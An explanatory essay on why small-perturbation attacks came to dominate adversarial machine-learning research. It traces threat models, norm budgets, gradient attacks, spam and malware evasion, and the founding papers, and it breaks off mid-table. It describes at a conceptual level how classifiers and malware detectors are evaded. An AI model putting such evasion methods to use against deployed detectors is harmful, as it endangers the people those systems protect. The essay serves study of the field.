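# Why small-perturbation attacks came to dominate research on adversarial machine learning

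## What a small-perturbation attack is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine-learning systems under deliberate attack. An attacker can tamper with the data a system learns from, extract private information from it, or give it an input designed to make it err once it is running. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Examples include a spam email whose careful wording gets it past a filter and a mask that unlocks a stranger's phone.

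In a small-perturbation attack, the attacker starts from an ordinary input that the system already handles correctly, usually a photograph, and may change it only slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Someone who attacks a running system can in principle send it anything, so it is puzzling that most machine-learning research on adversarial examples from about 2014 focused on this one kind of attack.

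In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They observe that much of the literature reserves the term for slightly altered copies of inputs that the model handles correctly. A reader who knows only the narrow meaning could easily conclude that small changes are the only kind of attack. Below, the term has the broad meaning.

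### Classifiers and gradients

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses road signs as its running example, with a classifier that takes a picture and labels it "stop" or "yield". The classifiers at issue here are neural networks, which compute their answers using a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on labelled pictures and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives little weight to the right answer. The trained classifier in effect divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one per class. The borders of these regions only approximate the true ones, and an attacker looks for places where the two disagree.

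To lower the loss, training software computes how much it would rise or fall if each parameter changed a little. An attacker can use the same calculation on the input, holding the parameters fixed and computing how much the loss would change if each number in the input changed a little. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. For a photograph, it shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the network towards a mistake.

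### Measuring the size of a change

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per picture. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. An attack adds a list of 3,072 changes, written δ, to the picture x.

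A norm turns such a list into a single size. Three are common:

- L0 counts how many values changed at all. (Mathematicians would not call it a true norm, but the name has stuck.)
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the old picture and the new one: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that the attacker may use. The budget that turns up most often for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞. Every one of the 3,072 values may then move up or down by as much as eight steps of brightness, about 3 per cent of the full range. If an attack uses the whole allowance everywhere, the straight-line distance comes to

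$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 1.74,$$

and it can never be more than that.

The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, sets budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly can move each value by only about 2.3 steps of brightness, but one who uses it all on a single value can shift that value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids. Neither set of permitted pictures contains the other, so a model that withstands one kind of attack may fail against the other.

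### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

In security research, a threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that if a defence is proposed without one, the claim that it works is either untestable or trivial to refute.

The two main kinds of attack are untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "yield" for a stop sign.

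A white-box attacker knows the model's complete internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls cases in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters. Black-box access is more realistic for many deployed products, but researchers still favour white-box tests, partly because of a principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. A model that survives an attacker who knows everything should also survive one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

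Capabilities are harder to settle, because the problem is only meaningful if the attacker is limited in some way. If an attacker paints a yield sign over a stop sign, a classifier that answers "yield" is right, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, noting that swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. The limit has to keep the correct answer fixed while the input changes. A small perturbation budget does this without anyone having to label the new pictures, because if the original shows a cat, every picture within a tiny distance of it presumably shows a cat too.

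This reasoning depends on the task. An attacker who alters a malicious program needs it to still run and do its damage, but the change doesn't have to be small. Rando and colleagues note that a chatbot should never give a harmful answer, whatever the user typed. The attacker has no original text whose meaning must be preserved, and researchers almost always set no bound on the input.

### The standard rules and the usual score

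Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers that proposed defences and inferred a common set of rules behind well over fifty of them. The defender trains a model and commits to it. The attacker then receives a random input x with correct label y, in practice from the test set. The attacker may add any change δ whose norm is at most ε, and wins if the model gets x + δ wrong. In most evaluations the attacker has white-box access. These standard rules grew out of early demonstrations on image classifiers.

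As a formula, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker cannot alter, and p specifies the norm (2 for L2, ∞ for L∞). The attacker looks for the change within the budget that makes the model's loss as large as possible. The attacker's goal is a wrong answer, but an answer is either wrong or not, so the attack uses the loss as a substitute. The loss varies smoothly, which lets a gradient-based search find changes that increase it.

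The best-known version of the formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it with a general set of allowed changes and said that for images this set should capture perceptual similarity, but they used an L∞ limit and left richer notions of similarity to future research. They also added the defender, who chooses the parameters θ that minimize the maximum loss the attacker can cause, averaged over the data. Adversarial training, which means training a model on freshly attacked inputs, is an attempt to do this. The attacker's half of the formula has hardly changed since, and Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) start from a nearly identical version in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*.

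Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so they run one or more attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because the attacks may miss changes that would fool the model, and a weak attack can make a fragile model look safe.

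*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports how much these attacks reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 93.55 per cent of untouched test pictures correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 37.51 per cent with an L∞ budget of 1/255, which is a single step of brightness, to 5.62 per cent at 2/255, and to 0.00 per cent at 8/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would have scored about 10 per cent. After adversarial training, the same type of network scored 83.85 per cent on untouched pictures and 45.52 per cent at 8/255.

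### Other limits an attacker might face

The standard rules are one of many ways to constrain an attacker's input. Gilmer and colleagues sorted these constraints into five kinds.

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a starting input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect. A driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, while a police officer sees nothing odd, would come close to this case.
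- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker again receives a starting input, but any change will do as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that searches for copies of the broadcast. Cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen is obvious to everyone watching, and the viewers put up with it.
- *Non-suspicious input.* There is no fixed starting point. The attacker may make any input that would strike a person as genuine, such as a television advertisement that sounds innocent and also causes a voice assistant in the room to buy something.
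- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may make anything that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input.* Anything goes. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera whatever works.

The standard rules most closely match indistinguishable perturbation, the narrowest of the five. In both, the attacker cannot choose the starting input and must stay close to it. A spammer faces neither restriction. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would *need* an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. They also found the licence plate example unconvincing, since a driver could more easily spoil the photograph with a spray.

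Even with the narrowest kind, norms only roughly match what people see. Hardly anyone would notice if a whole picture moved sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures this changes nearly all the values, so the change is large in every one of these norms. Two altered pictures can also be the same L2 distance from an original while one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. A norm limit therefore excludes many changes that nobody would see, and a generous limit also allows some obvious ones.

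### "Imperceptible" as a loose label

Papers often describe small-perturbation attacks as imperceptible. NIST writes only that the altered inputs "often" are. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the changes in more recent work were usually large enough to see. One budget they discuss, 0.3 in L∞ for black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, lets each pixel change by nearly a third of the range from black to white. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports visible artefacts when an attack has to work reliably against networks built to resist it.

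The threshold at which people notice a perturbation differed between two studies. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and asked whether each had been altered. Viewers mostly missed changes of 1/255 but caught more than 80 per cent of those at 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10. They had just seen examples of altered pictures, so they knew what to look for. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side on a scale from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). Average ratings stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8 brightness steps and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. The studies used different pictures, attacks and questions, so they don't give a single threshold for visibility.

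Croce and colleagues say that the budgets in their ranking should be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, because a picture of a cat covered in visible coloured speckle still shows a cat. Duhme and colleagues add that researchers often pick ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. "Small" is therefore a safer word than "imperceptible" for what the standard rules require.

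### Four explanations

One possible reason this problem attracted so much of the research is convenience. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that researchers favoured these attacks because one short equation defines them and because working on them requires no knowledge of the application, such as what makes a program run or an email persuasive.

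A second answer is that small perturbations offer a way to study how networks differ from human vision. A network that outperforms people on ordinary photographs and then fails after a change they can barely see must be doing something quite unlike what people do. A third answer is that a problem with a clear score may bring researchers publications, rankings and grants whether or not it matters outside their field. A fourth, which many researchers gave in their own papers, is that they believed small perturbations were a real threat to deployed systems, from self-driving cars to malware detectors. More than one of these answers can be true, and a researcher's stated reason for choosing a problem may not be what made the problem popular.

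## What the founding papers say about the choice of problem

The early papers on adversarial examples record what their authors were trying to do and the order in which different reasons for studying small changes appeared, but they cannot explain why thousands of other researchers later chose the same problem. The papers come from two largely separate groups. Computer security researchers began publishing on how to evade spam filters in 2004 and later turned to malware detectors. In 2013, researchers who wanted to know what neural networks learn found that tiny changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it.

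### Spam filters and malware detectors

By 2004 spammers had learned to fool filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers had to rebuild the filter by hand after each new trick. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wanted to automate part of that work. They treated filtering as a game in which the spammer gains something when a spam email gets through but loses something with each change made to it, because an email that departs too far from the original sales pitch no longer sells anything. The spammer looks for the set of changes that will fool the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

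In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for getting an email through and lost one for each word added, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. In a second version, the spammer lost units for each character added, and in a third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. One collection held 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. With a moderate penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. Once the spammer could add words, that filter missed all 481, while one designed to account for the spammer's strategy missed 93.

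This attack already has a budget and a starting point, as in the standard rules of later research, but the starting point is an email that the spammer wants to send and the budget represents lost sales. The researchers chose the figure of 20 themselves, so the experiment shows how to reason about a spammer's costs but doesn't measure them.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers do not know the inside of the filter. Their attacker sends test messages, sees which ones the filter blocks, and tries to find a cheap message that passes without sending too many. The cost of a message x is its weighted distance from the spammer's ideal message, xᵃ:

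$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

Each weight aᵢ is the cost of changing one feature of the email. Removing the product's name, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek said they picked this family of costs because it is "easy to analyze but still captures interesting adversarial problems". In the simplest version, every weight is one. If the features record which words an email contains, the cost is then the number of words that differ, which is the L0 measure. Convenience therefore influenced the choice of distance in security research too, nine years before anyone proposed the L∞ limit for images.

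Other security researchers considered a wider range of attacks. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used a network intrusion detection system as their running example. They classified attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system, whether the attacker targets a particular input or any input will do, and whether the aim is to slip something past the system or to cause so many errors that its administrators switch it off. Slipping an input past a finished classifier is only one part of this scheme, and the size of the change to the input plays no role in it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which grew out of a 2010 talk, Huang, Joseph and colleagues discussed how the limits on an attacker depend on the application.

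The security paper closest to later work on images grew out of an attempt to evade a malware detector. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier, one that does more than add up weighted features. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio's team wondered whether an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would do better, and realised that they could use the gradient to find which features to change.

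The result was a joint paper with Šrndić and Laskov, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their attacker solves

$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where x⁰ is the original malicious file, g(x) is the classifier's score for how malicious a file looks, and d is a distance. Apart from notation, this is very nearly the problem that image researchers would later adopt. The difference lies in how the limit is chosen. Biggio and colleagues wrote that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or costs. For PDF files they used the number of keywords that the attacker adds. They allowed no removals, because removing an object can corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. Against a linear classifier, between five and ten added keywords were almost always enough.

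Before the PDF experiment, the paper demonstrates the attack on images of handwritten digits, altering a 3 so that a classifier labels it a 7. Biggio and colleagues called this "a toy example" and used it to let readers see what the attack does. They described malware detection as the more realistic test. Within a few years, altering pixels had become the main problem and malware a secondary one.

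### The discovery in neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported two surprises in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and small perturbations were the second. The first concerned a network's units, which each do a small calculation that the network combines with others. Earlier researchers had tried to interpret single units by finding the pictures that activated them most. Szegedy and colleagues found that the pictures that most activated random combinations of units formed equally meaningful groups, which cast doubt on the idea that each unit stands for something in particular.

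The second surprise came from testing an assumption. Researchers expected a network that classifies a picture correctly to do the same for every picture very close to it, since a tiny change does not normally turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest picture x + r to which the network f gives some chosen wrong label l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,\;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

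The last condition keeps the m pixel values within their normal range. The formula sets no limit on the size of the change, because the search is meant to discover that size. According to Biggio and Roli, the team had expected large changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible on every network they tried, and small size became a rule only later.

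The experiments that followed were also about how networks work. On handwritten digits, changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong left the digits barely readable, yet the network still got 51 per cent of them right. The team then trained two networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. When they scaled up the changes to 0.1, the other network misclassified 43 per cent of the altered digits, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same strength. The effect was evidently not specific to one network. They also trained a network partly on altered pictures to improve its accuracy on ordinary digits.

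The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" to this line of research, but it mentions no attacker and no security risk. None of its 13 references is to the work on spam or malware. Gilmer and colleagues describe it as one origin of the later focus on small perturbations, and they also note that it had no security motive.

### A fast attack and a score

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which add up weighted inputs. A change too small to matter in one pixel can have a large total effect when thousands of pixels each change in the harmful direction. This explanation led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs only one gradient calculation and changes every pixel by the same amount, ε.

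"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" limits the largest change to any pixel because cameras and image files discard differences finer than one brightness step, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In the paper's best-known demonstration, on a photograph, the limit (ε) was 0.007, which is one brightness step of an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale.

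"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a much larger limit for handwritten digits, where ε is 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps. Any camera or image file would record a change that large. A footnote instead justifies the limit on the grounds that each pixel in these pictures is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits after such a change. The paper's justification therefore shifts from what a sensor can record to what a person can recognise. Neither is based on what an attacker is able to change or needs to hide.

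Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a fast form of adversarial training. Under the 0.25 attack, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the digits and an adversarially trained one 17.9 per cent. The paper's abstract omits this result and reports that the method lowered the error on ordinary digits. On the original network, that error fell from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues evidently valued attacked inputs at least partly as a way to train more accurate networks.

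An appendix covers a problem that doesn't involve small changes. The researchers fed 10,000 pictures of pure random noise to a network trained on digits. It should have recognised nothing, but it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 per cent of them. This test is close to what Gilmer and colleagues later called unconstrained input. It is also easy to score, since any confident answer to noise is wrong, so ease of scoring cannot fully explain why the body of the paper is about small perturbations while noise is left to an appendix. The researchers did report being disappointed that training a network to reject plain noise completely did not noticeably improve its accuracy on real digits, whereas adversarial training did.

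### The toy-problem statement

Goodfellow later gave another account of the choice, in a 2018 paper he wrote with Gilmer and three others. They write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-limited adversarial examples as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy", and had hoped that the solution would carry over to other problems. If this account is right, the most influential version of the problem was deliberately simplified from the start, partly to make evaluation easy.

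"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) does not say that small perturbations were chosen as a problem that was easy to evaluate. It never uses the phrase "toy problem" or suggests that a solution would carry over to other kinds of attack. It presents the errors as evidence of "fundamental blind spots" in the way people train networks, and ends by calling for models that behave more stably near the training data. One passage is relevant to ease of evaluation. It compares adversarial training to asking a person to label new pictures, except that a simple rule replaces the person and copies the label from a nearby picture. But that passage is about training and does not give the rule as a reason for choosing the problem.

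The later statement may still be accurate, since researchers often leave such motives out of their papers. But it is a recollection from four years afterwards, and it supports the argument of the paper it appears in, that the field had mistaken an abstract game for a security problem. It also does not cover the motives of people who joined the field later. Readers of the 2014 paper alone would not have learned that its authors saw the problem as a stepping stone.

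Gilmer and colleagues add that the hope had not come true, because the best defences against norm-limited changes did not seem to help against other attacks. They tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They left each digit and a narrow margin around it untouched and changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. A person could still read every digit, but the defended network got them all wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, and half the time it took six attempts or fewer. Mądry and colleagues had never promised protection against either change, so these failures are evidence that the toy problem is a poor guide to other attacks, not that the defence fails at what it was built to do.

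In a footnote under his own name, Goodfellow defended small-perturbation research that reveals something basic about neural networks, arguing that it might later prove useful for security.

### Security becomes the stated reason

Neither of the first two neural-network papers gives security as a motive. By mid-2018, papers on defences routinely opened with security concerns. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications" of neural networks and another that describes "a great security danger" to commercial systems. They cite 70 works that treat resistance to restricted changes as a gain in security, and nine follow-up works on adversarial examples that had other motives. Gilmer and colleagues were looking for defence papers, so these counts do not represent the whole field, but they show how common the security argument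 had become. Few of the papers described a real attack in detail. Typical examples were an altered road sign, a doctored cheque and a car with slight changes to its bodywork.

The explanation for keeping ε small changed as well. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, later revised) documents a widely used collection of attack software. It introduces the fast gradient attack with the remark that a larger ε is more likely to fool the model but makes the change "easier to detect by a human". In 2014 the limit had marked the changes that a good classifier should ignore. Here it serves to hide the attack, as though someone were inspecting the pictures. The formula is the same under both explanations, so researchers could give the problem a security motive without changing their experiments.

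Biggio and Roli date the surge of interest to 2014 and count more than 150 papers on countermeasures in the two years before they wrote. The motive therefore changed sometime between the end of 2014 and 2017, without an announcement in any single paper.

A 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues helped to settle the rules. It presented their formula and a defence for handwritten digits. A year later, Gilmer and colleagues reported that nobody had broken the defence under its own L∞ rules, despite many attempts. The formula did not require a particular norm, but researchers who wanted to compare results had good reason to keep L∞.

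The other was a public contest at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the research group Google Brain organised it to speed up research on adversarial examples and robust classifiers. It had separate contests for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), by the team that won both attack contests, describes the rules. The organisers supplied 5,000 photographs and set the permitted change at between 4 and 16 brightness steps. Each attack produced one altered copy of every photograph, and every defence then had to classify all the copies.

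*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the entry that won the defence contest, placing first of 107 teams. The entry faced 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks. The organisers ran everything on their own computers and scored each defence on its accuracy. Entrants could choose any method, but they all had the same starting photographs, limit on changes and measure of success. Work on cropped images or attacks built from scratch would not have improved their scores.

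The contest also shows how much a few people shaped the problem. Goodfellow was an author of the 2013 discovery, the 2014 attack, the contest report and the 2018 critique. Alexey Kurakin, the lead organiser, had shown that adversarial examples could work in the physical world and was the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. He then helped to organise a successor, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), with a maintainer of the CleverHans software. This overlap between the people who supplied attacks, software and contests helps explain how a convention could spread quickly. It does not show whether the 107 teams entered for the prizes, the science or the security, and the contest papers report no survey of their motives.

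### Two literatures and a dispute over who came first

Biggio and Roli complain that many papers on neural networks date the study of adversarial machine learning to 2014. They trace it to spam research in 2004 and mention earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material. NIPS hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. In their account, researchers who came to the subject through deep learning rediscovered techniques that security researchers already knew, including attacking a substitute model when the real one is hidden and taking repeated gradient steps while staying within a distance limit.

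Biggio and Roli wrote part of the older literature, so they had a stake in this history, but the reference lists support their account. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy cite any of the spam or malware papers, although that work had already shown that linear classifiers are easy to fool. Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, also found that research on perturbation defences had mostly developed without close connections to earlier security work.

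Later authors disagree about who deserves credit. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) says Szegedy and colleagues were the first to introduce evasion attacks against deep learning. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio's group with the first gradient-based evasion attacks and says this work anticipated the discovery in deep networks. Both can be right, because they describe different achievements. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described an attacker who makes limited changes to fool a classifier. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers, including a neural network with a single hidden layer. In December of that year, Szegedy and colleagues showed that almost invisible changes fool large networks trained on photographs, and only this last result led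 to the surge of research that followed.

When small-perturbation attacks took off in 2014, there were already ten years of published work in which the limits on the attacker depended on the application. Researchers therefore had an alternative when they adopted a norm budget, although many of them may not have known about it.

Many later papers assume that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible, an assumption Biggio and Roli trace to this split. It made sense for Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted to measure how sensitive a network is, because the smallest harmful change is a natural measure of sensitivity. An attacker who can add 50 keywords to a malicious file will instead use as many as help, preferably enough to make the detector confident that the file is harmless. An attack that only just succeeds will fail if the defender adjusts the threshold slightly.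 Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a system's accuracy as the attacker is allowed larger changes, from none up to the largest the application permits.

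## How much of the research used small perturbations

Small-perturbation attacks clearly made up a large part of the research on adversarial examples after 2014, but it is hard to say how large. Most counts sort papers by topic or by type of input, such as images or text. They do not record whether the attacker faced a limit on the size of the change, which is usually stated only in a paper's description of its experiments. One survey examined the rules attackers had to follow, but only in a selected group of papers. The rest of the evidence comes from counts of the whole field and a few studies of its mix of topics.

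### The survey of defence papers

Gilmer and colleagues found the standard rules in nearly every defence paper they surveyed, but gave no exact count for the 70 they cited. Many of the papers never stated their rules, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from how each defence was tested and from informal remarks.

The selection of papers is a bigger problem than the missing tally, because it prevents the survey from showing what share of all research on adversarial examples used small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues looked for papers that defended against restricted changes to correctly handled inputs and gave security as the reason, so a paper about spammers who write their emails from scratch could not have been included. They also excluded earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, and defences meant to improve ordinary accuracy or to imitate biology.

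The rules for attackers varied little within this group. Hardly any of the papers restricted the attacker in another way or let the attacker pick the starting input. Even in malware detection, two defences used an L0 budget, which limited how many features the attacker could change.

The 70 papers seem to have been a substantial part of the defence research of the time. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 countermeasure papers, though they covered a different period and may have defined a defence differently.

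### The size of the field

The best-known list of papers on adversarial examples belongs to Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences. Carlini (2018), a reading guide for newcomers, links to this "unfiltered" list of all papers on the subject. When he last updated the guide, in November 2019, he wrote that the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the Waseda University research group that has since continued the list. This implies average growth of about 40 papers a week between those dates.

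The continuation by Waseda University had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about 56 a week. This doesn't prove that research sped up, because a computer program now selects the entries and may use different criteria for what belongs to the subject.

Other counts are similar in size. Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft put the number of papers on adversarial machine learning at more than 2,300 in six years (Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*). *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples. To collect the defences, the team searched 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 that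 might propose defences. At both stages, the team chose to include some irrelevant papers rather than miss a defence. They then kept only defences for image classifiers, because there were so many of that kind.

These totals cover all work on adversarial examples or on adversarial machine learning as a whole, so they don't show what share of papers used small perturbations or whether that share changed over time.

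### The mix of topics up to 2022

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a better guide to the mix. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups papers into clusters by which ones cite each other. One of their three areas was robustness, meaning research on systems that usually work but fail in some circumstances, whether or not someone causes the failure. They found three clusters of robustness research and estimated from samples how many papers in each were relevant.

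| Main content of the cluster | Papers | Relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Almost only adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, some uses of AI in cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying systems, some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

The first cluster holds 72 per cent of the papers. That figure probably overstates the dominance of adversarial examples, because Toner and Acharya found their clusters using key phrases that included "adversarial example" but neither "poisoning" nor "backdoor". They also defined adversarial examples broadly, including stickers on a stop sign and attacks on speech recognition.

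The two most cited papers in these clusters were the founding papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, both about small perturbations, which is a hint about what the other papers studied. The clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014, grow slowly from about 2015 and grow much faster from around 2017, so most of this research evidently grew out of the discovery in neural networks rather than the older work on spam. But a paper can cite the founding papers and still study a different attack, so the share of research that used small perturbations can't be calculated from the citations either.

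Experts from industry, universities and government made a similar judgement at a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the resulting report, says that adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research "by some counts". It adds that this research concentrates on a few types of attack, such as adversarial examples, which may not be realistic. Its example of an unrealistic assumption is that an attacker can alter individual pixels, which most image research under the standard rules assumes.

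The 1 per cent figure needs correcting because it covers more than robustness research. According to the endnotes, it comes from Toner and Acharya, who compared about 15,000 papers in three areas with 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mainly of AI research. The areas were robustness, interpretability (trying to explain what goes on inside a model) and reward learning (trying to teach a system what people want). The three robustness clusters alone come to about a third of 1 per cent. Toner and Acharya warned that their clusters miss relevant papers elsewhere, so the true share could be higher. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the 10,000 possible papers on adversarial examples were 1.6 per cent of those searched. By either estimate, small perturbations dominated a specialism but never took up much of AI research as a whole.

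The workshop report takes its numbers from Toner and Acharya, so it adds expert opinion but not a second count. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) provide a separate count in *FRAME*, which presents a method for assessing the risks of attacks on machine-learning systems. They searched leading journals and conferences for papers on attacks published since 2010 and used a language model to extract the details of each attack. They checked 50 of the resulting records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8, so small differences in their results mean little.

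The large differences are still informative. Computer vision accounted for 56 per cent of the papers and cybersecurity for 21 per cent. The number of vision papers rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. Over that period, vision papers outnumbered cybersecurity papers three to one and language papers ten to one. More than 80 per cent of the recorded attacks aimed to make a model give wrong outputs. Far fewer tried to extract private information or slow a system down.

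These figures are consistent with a field that mainly studied small changes to photographs, but other kinds of research would produce them too. Putting a visible sticker on a road sign and tampering with a vision model's training pictures are also attacks on computer vision that aim at a wrong output. Shapira and colleagues did not record the size of the changes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) has the same limitation. It identified more than 400 papers from three years of six leading vision and machine-learning venues, and found that even at the general machine-learning venues most of the work used vision models for its tests.

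Croce and colleagues wrote in 2020 that norm-limited perturbations were the most widely studied threat model. They described alternatives, including shifted images and altered colours, as an active area of research. They gave no count, and their own ranking depends on norm limits, but they knew this research well and had no obvious reason to misdescribe it.

### What the list contained in August 2026

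The recent evidence is different because the continuation of Carlini's list shows every paper's title, along with a score from the program that selects the papers. The program was trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries to identify words typical of papers on the list. It gives more weight to words that are frequent in one paper but rare in others, combines the weights into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and lists every new paper that scores at least 40 per cent.

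In a test on papers held back from training, the program had an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list above a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8 per cent of the time. But the program only recognises vocabulary. It cannot detect whether an experiment had a perturbation budget, and words such as "attack" and "robust" appear in many kinds of security research.

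The cut-off also matters. Of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, 55 scored below 50 per cent. They include a study of Spectre, a security flaw in processor chips, and one of a mathematical game about dividing resources between contests. Judging by their titles, neither has much to do with adversarial examples.

Higher up the list, the papers are mostly about attacks on machine learning, but of many kinds. Certain words identify some of them:

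| Words in the title | Meaning | Titles |
|---|---|---|
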